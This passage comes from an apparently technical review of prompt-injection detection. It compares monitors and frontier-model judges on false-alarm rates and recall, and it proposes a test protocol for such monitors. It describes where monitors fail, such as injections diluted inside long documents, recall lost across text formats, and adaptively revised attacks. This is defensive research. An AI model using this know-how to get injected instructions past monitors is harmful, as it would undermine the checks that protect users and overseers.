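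The contract system caught 90% of injected instructions and flagged no clean contracts. Some clean contracts contained a harmless instruction addressed to AI reviewers. Haiku flagged 80% of these and Opus cleared them all, so two models from the same family don't always make the same errors.

The system's false alarm rate of zero needs a confidence interval. Haiku's false alarm rates of 1.67% and 5.00% correspond to one and three contracts out of 60, but not to any whole number of contracts out of the 683 and 510 in the two collections. If the system's zero also comes from 60 contracts, its true rate could be as high as 6%. If it comes from 683, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%.

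### Frontier models as judges

A judge can easily be the weak point. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on web pages in October 2026. The test set had 9,175 pairs of pages, each made up of an attacked page and a copy that differed only in lacking the injection. Most of the injections came from live websites.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the models that worked from a prompt alone, but it flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. GPT-5.5 flagged 19% to 21%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector with 0.8 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues trained on similar pairs, beat them all. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

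The table applies their results on HTML pages to the scan's 92 true alarms and 9,999 false alarms. Half the test pages contained attacks, so each model's accuracy and false alarm rate determine its recall.

| Judge | Clean pages flagged | Attacks caught | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 98% | 90 | 2,099 | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 97% | 89 | 1,432 | 6% |
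| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4% | 80% | 74 | 403 | 15% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 98% | 90 | 135 | 40% |

These figures assume independent errors, which is probably optimistic. On the other hand, the models read whole pages and used one general prompt. With a prompt written for contract review, Opus 4.8 flagged no clean contracts, so a specific prompt may help a lot. BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data.

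This benchmark may overstate recall for all of them. It includes a live page only if at least four of six votes by three frontier models were that the page contained an injection, which excludes attacks that such models tend to miss.

The false alarm rate of a language model that answers yes or no is also hard to adjust. Heimann and colleagues could not set theirs to 1%, because the model's confidence scores took only a few distinct values.

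### A test protocol

The main result should be recall at a fixed document-level false alarm rate, with the threshold set in advance on separate documents. AUC is a poor substitute for this. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), every method, including the language model judge with the highest AUC, caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) also reports recall at 1%, but sets the threshold on the same benign texts used in the test, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

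The test should vary document length, span length and position separately, because an average can hide the results for the cases that matter most. Three values of each give 27 combinations. If testers insert injections into the same 100 clean documents for every combination, a recall of 90% for one combination has a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%.

Each contaminated document needs two controls: the original and a copy with a harmless insertion of similar length. Heimann and colleagues found that a detector's score on an injected contract depended strongly on its score for the same contract before the injection. One detector, from Horizon Labs, separated injected contracts from clean ones well but also reacted to harmless insertions, so it was partly detecting the edit itself.

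Scoring each injection on its own helps explain why the monitor missed it. ProtectAI's first classifier recognized three of four chat-style injections in isolation, but flagged them only 2% of the time inside a contract, which suggests that the surrounding text diluted the signal. If an injection scores low even on its own, the monitor needs a better scorer.

Testers should use the same text extraction as the live system. Chen and colleagues converted each page to several formats and checked that the injection survived, but recall for some types of attack was still 14 to 16 percentage points lower on Markdown than on HTML. Testers should also include attacks that adapt to the system. The original injections in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, but after repeated revision they succeeded on 31% to 95%, depending on the agent.

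For each attack that raises an alarm, the test should record how much the span marked by the monitor overlaps the injected span. If the two don't overlap at all, the attack should count as missed, because a judge would then read the wrong passage.

A latency report needs both an average and a figure for the slowest documents. If a scan takes 10 milliseconds and a judge takes two seconds on the 1% of documents it sees, the average is 30 milliseconds, but a flagged document takes just over two seconds.

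Fresh benign traffic is the best check on the false alarm rate. The monitor can run for a few weeks without blocking anything, as Constitutional Classifiers++ did, while people review its alarms. Inserting known injections into copies of the same documents gives an up-to-date estimate of recall.

Precision can fall on live traffic even when the threshold still works, if malicious inputs are rarer there. Locate-and-Judge raised no false alarms on 120 benign skills in the laboratory, but its precision on public marketplaces was 83%, and Etteib and colleagues suspected that the two sets of skills differed. The drop could occur without such a difference, because malicious skills were much rarer on the marketplaces. Even if every disputed case was a false alarm, the false alarm rate there was only about 0.1%, while zero out of 120 is compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

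Confidence intervals should treat documents, not windows, as the independent units. In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (September 2026), Shi, Zhang and Shi used simulations and wearable-sensor data to measure the effect of treating overlapping windows as independent. They compared two equally accurate classifiers using a test that should find a false difference 5% of the time. When the test treated windows as independent, it found a false difference 5.4% of the time without overlap and 16.9% when neighbouring windows shared three quarters of their data. In the sensor data, that much overlap produced almost four times as many windows but less than twice as much information.

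Treating windows as independent caused a much larger error when the goal was to predict which classifier would work better for new people. It falsely found a difference between classifiers 72.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% when each person counted once. For a monitor, the equivalent of a new person is a new document. A monitor's windows also overlap more, since consecutive 40-token windows that move one token at a time share 97.5% of their tokens.

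Sometimes even documents are too small a unit. One injection template that Khodayari and colleagues found appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Testers can handle both problems by resampling whole documents, or whole sources where documents share one, and recomputing the result each time.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that looks for instructions hidden from human readers. The tool slides a window over a document's text to find passages similar to ten phrases typical of such instructions. It then renders the part of the page containing each matching passage as an image, reads the image with character recognition, and flags suspicious words that are in the text but not in the image.

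Murray ran the monitor on all 3,257 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It flagged three, all false alarms caused by character-recognition errors. The false-alarm rate was therefore 0.092%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.019% to 0.27%. At those rates, a million similar papers a day would produce between 190 and 2,700 false alarms daily. At 68 seconds per paper, processing them would take about 790 laptops like Murray's running nonstop.

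PhantomLint also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, but Murray had collected most of these documents by searching for typical phrases, some of which were on the tool's own list. PhantomLint's recall could be lower on instructions that are worded differently.

Showing that a monitor meets the 0.01% limit from the start of this section takes a much larger test. Even with no false alarms, the test would need about 30,000 benign documents to establish with 95% confidence that the monitor's true false-alarm rate is below that limit.
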